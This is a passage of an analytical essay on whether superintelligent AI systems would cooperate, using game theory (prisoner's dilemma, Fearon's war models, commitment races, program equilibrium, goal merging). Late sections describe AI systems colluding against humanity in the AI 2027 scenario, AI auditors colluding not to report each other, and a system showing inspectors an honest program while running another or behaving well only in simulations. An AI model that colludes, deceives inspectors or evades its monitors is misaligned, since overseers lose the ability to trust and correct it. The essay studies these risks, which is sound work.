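These theorems imply that no government, however intelligent, can meet every reasonable demand at once, but they don't rule out a very good government. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) notes that people have never had an agreed measure of social welfare, as Arrow's theorem would suggest, but that human welfare has still risen over time. A country can function despite occasional voting cycles, and a market can make people rich even if it misses some worthwhile sales.

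The same paper argues, however, that human societies coped with their contradictions partly because their institutions were slow and only loosely connected. One ministry could favour the railway and another the hospital for years without either winning outright. An AI that decided quickly and linked all the institutions could not leave such conflicts unsettled. The worry is plausible, but it concerns how people set up the AI more than what the AI can do. A ruler can slow itself down, much as Kydland and Prescott wanted a legislature to do, and it can leave some matters to separate bodies that disagree.

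Human governments face all these limits too, usually with less information and patience, and they often do much worse than the theorems allow. A superintelligence would therefore have plenty of room to do better. But a minister could ask the same system to design a market for the two towns' water, get the same scheme, and still be able to reject it.

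## Why intelligent agents can fail to coordinate

Suppose each of the two towns on the river has its own superintelligence. Both systems mean well, but each works for its own town. According to the fourth premise, intelligent agents coordinate, so the two systems would agree on how much water each town takes and keep to the agreement. The premise matters because several companies and countries are trying to build such systems, and more than one may succeed.

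### When cheating pays whatever the other side does

Each town can limit the water it takes or pump freely. Suppose the results are as follows, in millions of pounds a year, with the upstream town's result first.

| | Downstream limits itself | Downstream pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream limits itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Upstream pumps freely | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the downstream town holds back, the upstream town gets 5 by pumping and 3 by holding back. If the downstream town pumps, the upstream town gets 1 by pumping and 0 by holding back. The upstream town does better by pumping in either case, and so does the downstream town, so both pump and get 1 each. They would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who can each shorten their own sentence by informing on the other. It is the simplest social dilemma, a situation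 in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

Better reasoning doesn't change the result. If the upstream system thinks the other town will hold back with probability *q*, pumping is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and holding back is worth 3*q*. Pumping is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* is, so even a perfect forecast of the other town's choice wouldn't change the system's decision. Two systems that held back because they misunderstood the game would do better than two that reasoned perfectly.

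Caring about both towns would help. A system that wanted the largest total for the two towns would always hold back, because that raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other town holds back and from 2 to 5 if it doesn't. So good intentions solve the problem only if both systems have them towards the same people. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, makes a similar point about AI alignment, which he thinks rules out conflict only when the systems have identical goals and both know it. A binding contract would also work, but somebody has to enforce it. (Machines that could read each other's code might manage without an enforcer.)

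### What repetition adds

The towns will share the river for many years, which gives each of them something to lose by cheating. Suppose each holds back until the other pumps freely, and from then on pumps freely forever. Let δ be how much a system values next year's money compared with this year's. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, so holding back is at least as good if

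3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

This holds whenever δ is at least one half. As with the promise about inflation, a patient AI would easily meet this condition, though it would also need to notice when the other town cheated. A known end date would undermine cooperation. If both towns knew that the river would dry up in ten years, neither would have a reason to hold back in the tenth year. Then neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

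Repetition makes a good agreement possible but doesn't determine which one the parties will reach. Suppose the upstream town pumps freely every second year while the downstream town always holds back. The upstream town then averages 4 and the downstream town 1.5. The downstream town may well accept this, because it would otherwise get 1. The reverse arrangement is just as stable. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient parties can sustain almost any pattern of average results that gives each of them more than it can secure alone. It also remains an equilibrium for both towns to pump freely every year. If the upstream town insists on its 4 and the downstream town on equal shares, each will regard the other as the cheat, and both may end up with 1.

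### Distrust without a conflict of interest

Cooperation can also fail when both sides want the same thing. Suppose two towns each have to build half of a bridge. The finished bridge would be worth £4 million to each town. A town that repairs its own roads instead gets £3 million for certain, and a town that builds its half alone gets nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

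There are two equilibria, one in which both towns build and one in which both repair their roads. Neither town gains by repairing its roads if the other builds, so each only needs to be confident enough that the other will build. A town should build if it thinks its partner is at least 75 percent likely to build, since its expected payoff is then at least 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is what it would get from repairing its roads.

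Intelligence ought to help here, because two systems that communicate well can tell each other their plans. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve such a problem if coordination were their only difficulty. Coordination is harder in larger groups. If the bridge needed ten other towns, and each was independently 95 percent likely to do its part, the chance of all ten doing so would be only about 60 percent, so a careful town would repair its roads instead.

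### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described how a new road can make every journey take longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city each morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road, where the travel time in minutes is the number of drivers on it divided by 100, and ends on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, and everyone arrives in 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

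The council then opens a free shortcut that takes no time and connects the two narrow roads. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is quicker than 45. So everybody drives down both narrow roads, and the journey takes 80 minutes. Nobody can do better by changing routes alone, because either of the old routes now takes 85.

Each of the 4,000 drivers has made the best individual choice. A superintelligent navigation assistant in each car would recommend the shortcut too, since a driver who used it while everyone else avoided it would arrive in about 40 minutes. A single system directing all the cars could do slightly better than the original 65 minutes by letting only 500 of them use the shortcut. Those drivers would take 45 minutes and the rest 67.5, for an average of 64.7. A toll that drivers disliked as much as 22.5 minutes of travel would produce the same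 pattern without anyone directing the cars. But someone with authority over the road would have to impose the toll, and a council of ordinary people could also just close the shortcut.

### Why rational states go to war

Fearon's article is mainly about war, a more dangerous failure to coordinate. War is costly, so whatever its outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from reaching such a deal.

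Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. If both put their chance of winning at 50 percent, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. Any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better than war. More generally, if one state wins with probability *p*, both sides prefer peace if that state's share is between

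100*p* − 10 and 100*p* + 10

The gap is always 20, the combined cost of the war. A deal that both states prefer to war exists as long as they can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling with their survival.

Now suppose each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then values war at 60 and won't accept less, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. With these costs, a deal is impossible whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120 percent.

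But Fearon, following Harsanyi, assumes that rational agents with the same facts reach the same estimate. Both sides can therefore put their own chance of winning at 70 percent only if at least one has private information, meaning facts that it knows and may benefit from hiding. They could avoid the war by sharing this information, but they may have good reasons not to. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't simply announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

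States can also fight when they agree about the odds. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and both know that each has an even chance of winning a war. The first state doesn't know whether war would do 10 or 40 worth of damage to its rival, and thinks both equally likely. To avoid war, the rival would concede up to 60 if the damage were 10, and up to 90 if it were 40. If the first state can make only one final demand, the rival will certainly accept a demand for 60. A demand for 90 has an even chance of being accepted or leading to war, which is worth 40 to the first state after 10 of damage to itself. That averages 65, so it demands 90 and accepts an even chance of war. Asking the rival would be useless, because it would claim the low figure either way. In July 1914 Russian ministers warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and German leaders dismissed the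 warnings as bluster.

The same difficulty stopped the buyer and seller of the bicycle from making a deal. A superintelligence would be much better at estimating a rival's strength, but a rival superintelligence would also be much better at hiding it.

### Promises between rivals

War can also start between states that know everything about each other. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, and the attacker's losses from fighting are worth 10. A surprise attack is then worth 60 on average. In any division of the prize, at least one side gets 50 or less, so at least one side would gain by attacking, even though both would prefer an even split to a war without surprise. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition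 doesn't help the gunslingers, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't punish it. Fearon doubts that an advantage this large has often caused a war by itself, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

He considers shifts in power more important in practice. Suppose a prize is worth 100 a year for three years, and the winner of a war keeps it from then on. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance from next year, and it loses 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 to it. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year the rising state will be strong enough to leave it only what a war would then be worth, 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110, so the declining state attacks. Both states would have preferred to split the prize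 evenly, for 150 each, but the rising state can't commit itself to keep sharing once it is strong enough to refuse.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to countries racing to build superintelligence. The essay gives a more than even chance that a country which gets there alone would gain a decisive advantage. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises, so its rivals might attack before it finished. Private information adds to this risk, because satellite images can show a data centre but not the algorithms running in it.

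Fearon's last explanation is that some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, can't be divided. He finds this less convincing because states can usually add money to the deal or draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly have for construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that indivisible prizes are another case of promises that nobody can enforce. With the numbers used above, a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 50 to each side and war only 40, so both should agree to toss. But the loser of the toss then has nothing, while war is still worth 40, so the loser has a reason to fight instead of accepting the result.

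Powell also warns against blaming too much on missing information. A state that learns more about its opponent can discover that no acceptable deal will last. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made one concession after another. It went to war after becoming more confident about what he wanted, because it wasn't willing to give him that.

These arguments are about states with no authority above them. Two towns in one country rarely fight over a river, because a court can enforce their agreement. Several AI systems that govern under a common constitution should also rarely fight, provided someone can make them obey it.

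### Aligned systems that can't agree

Machines might solve these problems better than states do. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict*, Clifton builds on Fearon's reasoning to consider AGIs, AI systems with general abilities at least as broad as a person's. He suggests that they could copy themselves and let a rival inspect the copy, which might reveal both what they know and what they have committed to do.

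Clifton still sees several ways intelligent systems could end up in a damaging conflict. In a race, a system might fall dangerously behind if it stopped to make itself easier to inspect. Early systems might also learn how to start a destructive conflict before they learn how to prove anything to each other. Even very advanced ones might be so complicated that the only way to find out when they would fight would be to simulate them, which would take a lot of computing power. He adds that a modest improvement could make things worse, because a system that can make its threats somewhat more believable may make more of them.

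Even if two systems can inspect each other, they may still choose different agreements. Torges gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war although both considered it a catastrophe. He argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been certain to avoid it. Two friends who want to go to a concert together face a small version of the problem if one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Suppose Bach is worth 3 to the first friend and 2 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 1 to the first and 5 to the second, and going alone is worth nothing to either. Stravinsky has the higher total, but Bach is more equal. If one friend follows Harsanyi and the other follows Rawls, the first could choose Stravinsky and the second Bach, and they would go to different concerts.

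Systems that different companies train separately might disagree in this way without anyone planning it, as people who grow up in different places do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Torges cites research in which Western students' average offers were typically 42 to 48 percent, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. An offer that seems normal in one place may therefore be an insult in another. Two systems could also have learned different assumptions about when a threat is a bluff.

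Agents could first try to agree on a standard of fairness. But each standard favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the standard too, and Torges sees no point at which this has to stop. A system that accepted every offer would avoid conflict, but others would exploit it and few developers would want to build it. Torges accepts that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to settle on a standard both sides can accept. For now he puts more hope in their developers, who have less to fight about because they don't yet know which standard would favour them. The developers could train their systems to be compatible, or build one system together.

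I would count this as a real gap in the premise, though the size of the gap is hard to judge.

People with different ideas of fairness make deals every day, usually because a bad deal is better than none. Superintelligent systems could do the same unless something already prevented them from accepting a bad deal.

### Commitment races

If one friend is already sitting in the Bach concert, the other will go there too, since going to Stravinsky alone is worth nothing to them. So whoever commits first gets their way. Committing first also works in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

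Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that AI systems could get into such races. Take the prize of 100 again, with a war worth 40 to each side. Suppose that before the two systems meet, each can irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 58. One system's results are then:

| | The other waits | The other commits |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 50 | 42 |
| It commits | 58 | 40 |

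Committing has the higher expected value unless the system thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to have committed already. If each puts that chance at 50 percent, both commit and end up in a war that neither wanted.

A more destructive war doesn't necessarily make the systems more careful. If war would leave both with nothing, committing to demand 58 is worthwhile only if the chance that the other has committed is below 16 percent. But each would also give up much more to avoid war, so both can demand more. Committing to demand 90 is again worthwhile whenever that chance is below 80 percent.

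In Kokotajlo's example, two systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently because they rely on different, respectable mathematical formulas for a fair bargain. Years later they meet, each makes what it considers a fair demand, and they end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could make this mistake because the pressure is to commit early, before it has thought the matter through, when it may not yet be very wise. He says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

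More flexible commitments may not solve the problem, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. A system could look at what its rival has committed to before making its own demand, or promise to back down if the two demands clash. Suppose Bob plans to look first at Alice's commitments. Alice can commit to demanding more from anyone who looked, because a person who looks is probably planning to give way. She can do the same to anyone who has promised to back down. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and risk a clash. DiGiovanni claims only that the ability to make such commitments doesn't guarantee agreement, not that a clash is inevitable.

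His reasoning relies on the simplified setting he describes in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, where only two systems meet at a time, so the model leaves out the effect of reputation. That is a large omission for governments, which deal with the same neighbours for decades while others watch. If a state extorts 90 percent from one neighbour, the next will be forewarned and probably in an alliance. Commitment races therefore seem most dangerous early on, when a few new systems have no shared history and each can gain a lot by moving first.

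### Harm that no single agent intends

The researcher Andrew Critch thinks a society of AI systems could do enormous harm without a war or any single culprit. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (Critch, 2021) compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others, so the group arrives no matter who is in front.

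In Critch's main story, companies that don't buy software to automate management fall behind those that do. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people wonderful things at very low prices, which makes it hard to show in court that they are harming anyone. Eventually their factories use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out. He retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the new companies, but competition leads to the same ending each time. He concludes that making each system safe isn't enough and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

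In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that this could happen only if the companies' AIs were badly misaligned. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would warn them that they were heading for disaster, use its resources to secure food and oxygen for them, and help arrange treaties to stop the competition. He also thought that looking after people would cost such a productive economy very little, so companies that did it wouldn't fall far behind. But he agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

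Critch answered that alignment could be lost gradually. In his example, a company's board meets regularly with its AI to check its decisions, but the meetings slow the company down. The AI warns that with fewer meetings it will make decisions the board likes less, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but any board that stopped alone would fall behind. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment, so the two disagree partly about what "misalignment" means.

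The remaining question is whether the parties could strike a deal. Another participant pointed out that a few governments together controlled a large share of the world economy and could impose one, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that they were about to die. That seems a strong reply to the story of extinction, since everyone would have the same overwhelming reason to stop. It is less convincing for smaller harms, like the 15 minutes that each driver loses to the shortcut, because heads of government will not meet to negotiate over them. Companies may not be allowed to bargain either, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. A law-abiding AI that had worked out the perfect agreement might therefore have to wait for a legislature to permit it.

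## Ways of cooperating that only machines would have

The two towns on the river pump too much water because neither can be sure what the other will do or hold it to a promise. Human negotiators have always faced these problems, but AI systems may not have to. Unlike a human minister, an AI system could in principle give its counterpart a readable copy of its mind and rewrite its own goals so that it sincerely wants a treaty to last. The fourth premise, that intelligent agents coordinate, may therefore be more plausible for machines than the human record suggests.

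Some writers also expect competition to favour cooperative machines. Developers can try far more kinds of mind than evolution did, and systems that work well together should outcompete those that don't. But a system that accepts help without giving any does better still, so competition would reward cooperation only if machines had good ways to detect and exclude such free riders.

### Programs that read each other's code

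Suppose each town writes a program to decide how much water it takes, and each program can read the other's code before deciding. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games of this kind, using the old idea in computing that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither town could do better by submitting a different program.

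Each town could submit a program that holds back if the other town's program is an exact copy of it and otherwise pumps freely. If both towns do this, the programs match and each town gets £3 million. If the upstream town submits a different program so that it can pump, the programs don't match, so the downstream program pumps and the upstream town gets at most £1 million. Neither town gains by switching, so they cooperate even if they will never meet again and no court exists. This works because a town that changes its program also changes what the other program does, whereas in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma one town's choice has no effect on the other's.

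This kind of cooperation breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs stop cooperating if a programmer adds a comment to one of them, even though comments don't change what a program does. If every country wrote its own version, the result would resemble what *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

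### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate with others written differently. Their simplest design, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back when facing it. If it finds one, it holds back. Otherwise it pumps. As long as the proof rules prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by pumping while it holds back.

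Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that both would wait for the other to go first.

1. If there is a proof that the upstream program holds back, the downstream program will find it and hold back too. The same is true the other way round.
2. So if there is a proof that both hold back, both really do hold back. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this conditional statement.
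3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, covers statements of this form. If standard arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
4. There is therefore a proof that both programs hold back. Each program finds what it needs, and both hold back.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and use somewhat different rules of proof. They don't need unlimited time either, since a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have checked this limited version by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

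FairBot also holds back against a program that always holds back, although it would earn more by pumping. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would pump against one that always pumps. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but pumps against a program that always holds back. Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing such a program to a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, though nobody thinks the host owes it anything. A well-meaning ruler should probably be kinder than PrudentBot to a trusting neighbour.

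Small differences in design can have surprising effects. Suppose a demanding program holds back only if it finds a proof that the other program will hold back, while a trusting program holds back unless it finds a proof that the other will pump. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) left open what happens when they meet. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the demanding program pumps and the trusting one holds back, so one town gets £5 million and the other nothing. Swapping "hold back" and "pump" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the opposite result. The two programs must therefore do opposite things, and since the demanding one never holds back against a program that pumps, it must be the one that pumps.

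### The choice of bargain

Program equilibria have a folk theorem like the one for repeated games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states that, with suitable limits on the programs allowed, an equilibrium can produce any set of average results that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others can't stop it from getting.

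For the river, as with repeated dealings, this allows both equal shares and a lopsided deal in which the upstream program tosses a coin to decide whether to pump and the downstream program never pumps. If the two towns submit programs that each accept only a different deal, both programs will pump, even though reading each other's code shows exactly why they failed to agree.

Barasz and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the original problem into a bargaining problem and don't help solve it. No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. They answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

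### Code that nobody understands

They are cautious partly because the exchange of code is so artificial. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and a rival with a perfect copy of them may still be unable to prove anything about what the network will do. Cooper and colleagues think such proofs may be impossible for some networks.

Alternatively, a program can run the other program and see what it does. If both programs try this, each runs a copy of the other, which runs another copy, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it holds back without checking. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its decision. Two of these programs will make a chain of about 20 runs on average before one holds back without checking, and each earlier run then copies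 that decision. Against a rival that always pumps, the program holds back only one time in twenty, so the rival averages £1.2 million instead of the £3 million it would get by cooperating.

The method works on programs that nobody understands, but with three players the number of runs grows quickly. Each program must run two others, so with the same 5 percent chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 new runs on average, and after ten steps the average is more than 600. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they stop together. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation can't reach every result the folk theorem allows.

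Running a copy also helps only if the copy behaves like the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game, leaving aside strategies that involve chance. In the river example, both towns then pump. The downstream town might be misled because the upstream town shows inspectors an honest program and runs a different one at night, or because the upstream town's system recognises a simulated drought and behaves well only in simulations.

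Even partial information about each other can help machines cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with simple programs that had only probabilities about which program they faced, and found that the programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. Two superintelligences might also avoid exposing their own minds by letting a short program that both could fully understand control the sluice gates. That seems a good solution when one piece of equipment decides the whole outcome, as the gates would if neither town could dig a well.

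A superintelligence might eventually make its own workings readable. AI 2027, a scenario about a race between American and Chinese companies to build superintelligence, describes a system that rewrites much of its own neural network as very long but readable code. If that is possible, the objection about opaque networks will weaken with time, but it would still be necessary to show that the readable system is the one in charge.

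### Merging goals

Two AI systems could also merge by building a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. Dai (2008), in the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, suggests that this might avoid the problems companies face whether they trade or merge. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. Companies that merge avoid those problems but have to supervise managers and staff who have interests of their own.

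Suppose the towns can afford one project between them, and each town's system scores the options from 0 to 10.

| | Upstream's score | Downstream's score | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation upstream | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fishery downstream | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Shared reservoir | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, the merged system builds the reservoir. Both original systems prefer the reservoir to tossing a coin between their favourites, which would be worth 5 to each. The reservoir scores highest as long as the upstream system's weight is between about 36 and 67 percent. If its weight is 80 percent, irrigation scores 8 and the reservoir 6.8, so the merged system chooses irrigation and the downstream town gets nothing it wanted.

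The two systems therefore have to bargain over the weights, and each has a reason to exaggerate its scores. If the downstream system doubled all its scores and the weights stayed equal, the fishery would score 10 and the reservoir 9.5. Harsanyi's theorem leaves open the same problem of choosing weights for a ruler adding up citizens' welfare. If the two systems merge, they have to solve it only once, which is an advantage if their circumstances will keep changing and they would otherwise have to renegotiate every year.

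Dai thinks merging would also make cheating easier to prevent. Proving what an existing system is running is hard, but both sides can watch a new one being built from the beginning. He suggests that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton. Minds that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking the change. That process might stop when two were left, because there would be no third party to check.

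Current AI systems don't store their goals as a table of scores that someone could copy and average. A merged system could instead have both networks score each option and add the results, but this works only if the scores reflect what each network would actually pursue. The two systems could also negotiate a set of aims and train a successor on it, much as coalition parties write a joint programme. If its training worked, the successor wouldn't have the old loyalties that coalition ministers keep. But the original systems would need a reliable way to give it the agreed goals, which is the alignment problem their own developers faced.

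Merging also poses a problem for a well-meaning system that its town can correct or switch off. After the merger, the downstream town can't switch off its half. The towns would have to agree on who controlled the successor before their systems could safely merge.

### An AI that enforces a treaty

AI 2027 describes a version of this idea for rival powers. The two sides' systems jointly design a new superintelligence that carries out a compromise between them or always obeys a treaty, and it gradually replaces both originals. Cheating becomes riskier as the replacement proceeds. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight its rival while 30 percent of its own computers work to uphold the treaty. Once the new system runs most of a country's computers, it also searches for any hidden data centres there.

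Binding a new superintelligence to a treaty would deal with the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, because a declining power would no longer depend on its rival's goodwill. But this works only after someone has solved alignment well enough to make the system follow the text. The treaty would also have gaps. If it divided a river's water between two towns and a third town then built a dam, the system would have to decide how to share the loss, and both towns would want to know in advance how it would decide.

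*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a follow-up scenario from 2026, gives a better idea of the practical difficulties. Three AIs agree to design an enforcer, but it has to run on special chips, and factories need almost a year to make enough of them. Until then, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, and have to hope that less than 5 percent of the total is hidden. The delay depends little on how intelligent the negotiators are.

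Under the deal, the two AIs that are hostile to people get three-quarters of outer space between them, although they would probably lose a war. The third, which is aligned with the United States, accepts a quarter because it wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but the reasoning is sound. A benevolent system may do badly in a negotiation with a ruthless one because it has more to lose from a fight.

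### Cheaper bargains between ordinary people

AI could also help people make agreements that are now too much trouble. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that neighbours could settle many disputes over noise or smoke by private bargains if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose lorries that pass at night do £5 of harm to each of 2,000 households, and a detour would cost the haulage company £4,000. The households would gain £10,000 from the detour, but if it costs £10 to involve each of them in a negotiation, the talks would cost £20,000. If each household had an AI agent that could negotiate for 5p, the talks would cost £100 and the bargain would be worth making.

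The 4,000 drivers delayed by the new shortcut could benefit in a similar way. Each car's navigation program might commit to avoiding the shortcut if every other program did the same, which would cut all the journeys from 80 minutes to 65. But even if each driver were 99.9 percent likely to join, the chance of all of them joining would be only about 2 percent. The agreement could let up to 100 drivers use the shortcut, but then everyone would want to be one of them, since they would arrive in 41 minutes and the others in 65.5. The programs could take turns, a rule that machines could work out and keep fairly easily. Someone would still have to stop drivers from using a program that ignored the agreement.

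Making negotiation easier also doesn't make people honest. A household's agent has reason to exaggerate the noise if the company is paying compensation, and to play it down if the households have to pay for the detour. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about the buyer and seller assumes that negotiating takes no time or effort. In the bicycle example, even the best workable scheme loses 16 percent of the possible gain, and it would still lose that much if two superintelligent agents did the haggling. The agents would probably help most where negotiating takes a lot of time and effort and people have little reason to lie, as when neighbours arrange to share a van.

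### A single ruler still has to coordinate

If merging were complete, or if one project won the race, the result would be a singleton. This would solve much of the problem described so far, since a singleton would have no rivals to fight. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* makes an economic argument for one. Companies stop growing partly because their employees have different aims, so a larger company spends more on monitoring, office politics and incentives. If every worker were a copy of one AI loyal to the same chief executive, most of those costs would disappear. According to the essay, there is no reason, purely in terms of output, why copies of a single AI shouldn't run the whole economy, and some countries will probably try this to out-compete the rest.

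*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work in progress from the research organisation Forethought, describes another route, in which the first project to build an AI with general abilities might improve it so quickly that the project became a world government in practice. This is more likely the faster the AI improves, the longer the improvement lasts and the less the project needs outsiders. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to run such a project, with each country's share of the votes fixed so that none could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. One superintelligence would then be at the top, but the governments directing it would still have to bargain with one another.

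Copies with identical goals can also get in each other's way. Suppose two copies each control one ambulance, and two crashes happen at once while the link between them is down. Both copies want one ambulance to reach each crash. If they choose at random, they send both ambulances to the same crash half the time. If they have the same information and always reason in the same way, they may do so every time. A simple rule, such as sending the northern ambulance to the northern crash, solves the problem, but someone has to think of it beforehand. A singleton would need an enormous number of these rules, or very good communication.

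Much of what the copies know would also be local. *AGIs as collectives* points out that even if developers train only one AGI, they will have strong reasons to run many copies of it and let them share what they learn. According to *What fully automated firms will look like*, a human chief executive sees little more than filtered reports, whereas a central AI might learn from everything its copies experienced. That would be a very large improvement. But if a million copies each wrote one page a day and the centre could carefully study only 10,000 pages, it would have to leave out 99 percent of them. It could learn from the rest more slowly through training, but urgent decisions, such as where to send an ambulance, can't wait for that. A sensible singleton would let its copies decide many things for themselves, and would then depend on the quality of decisions it hadn't examined.

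The people a singleton governs would keep their own aims. Merging the two towns' systems wouldn't make a farmer upstream care about fish downstream, and she would still have a reason to understate how much water she used. So the singleton would face the same limits as any ruler on collecting honest information and making credible promises. It might handle them better than two rival systems could, since a farmer couldn't play one system off against the other.

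### When cooperation is collusion

Better cooperation between AI systems can harm the public. People already make conditional commitments whenever they sign contracts, and some of these hurt everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. No shop can then win business by cutting its prices, so they can all charge as much as a monopoly would. Programs that read each other's code could keep prices just as high without a public promise that a regulator might notice.

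AI 2027 describes an extreme case, in which the American and Chinese systems propose a joint successor that will supposedly care about both countries. The compromise between the two systems is real, but it serves their own aims at humanity's expense. That plot needs AIs with bad intentions, but systems that each meant well by their own users could still make deals at other people's expense. For instance, the two towns' systems might divide the river's water perfectly between them and leave none for a third town further downstream.

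Collusion would be especially harmful if a government relied on AI systems to check one another. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each system has an incentive to report the other, but each does better by its own goals if neither reports. The openness that helps two towns keep an agreement could then help an auditor and the system it audits avoid reporting each other. An auditor has to inspect the system it is checking, but that system doesn't need to inspect the auditor. If the system can't inspect the auditor, it can't make its own silence depend on the auditor's.

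## Experiments on intelligence and cooperation in groups

More intelligent agents can find better agreements, but they can also find better ways to cheat, and it isn't clear from theory which effect is larger. Researchers have tested this by putting people and AI agents into games and shared tasks where they can gain by cooperating. More intelligent people cooperate more, but only in some games. In several studies of AI agents, capable models cooperated no better than weak ones, or worse, but in another the most capable model did far better than its predecessors.

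### Sorting people by intelligence

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports an experiment with 792 students. The students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play games for money. In some sessions all the players had high scores, and in others all had low scores, but the researchers did not tell them this. They played each game with a new anonymous partner. After every round the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing, so games lasted four rounds on average.

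The main game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earned these points each round:

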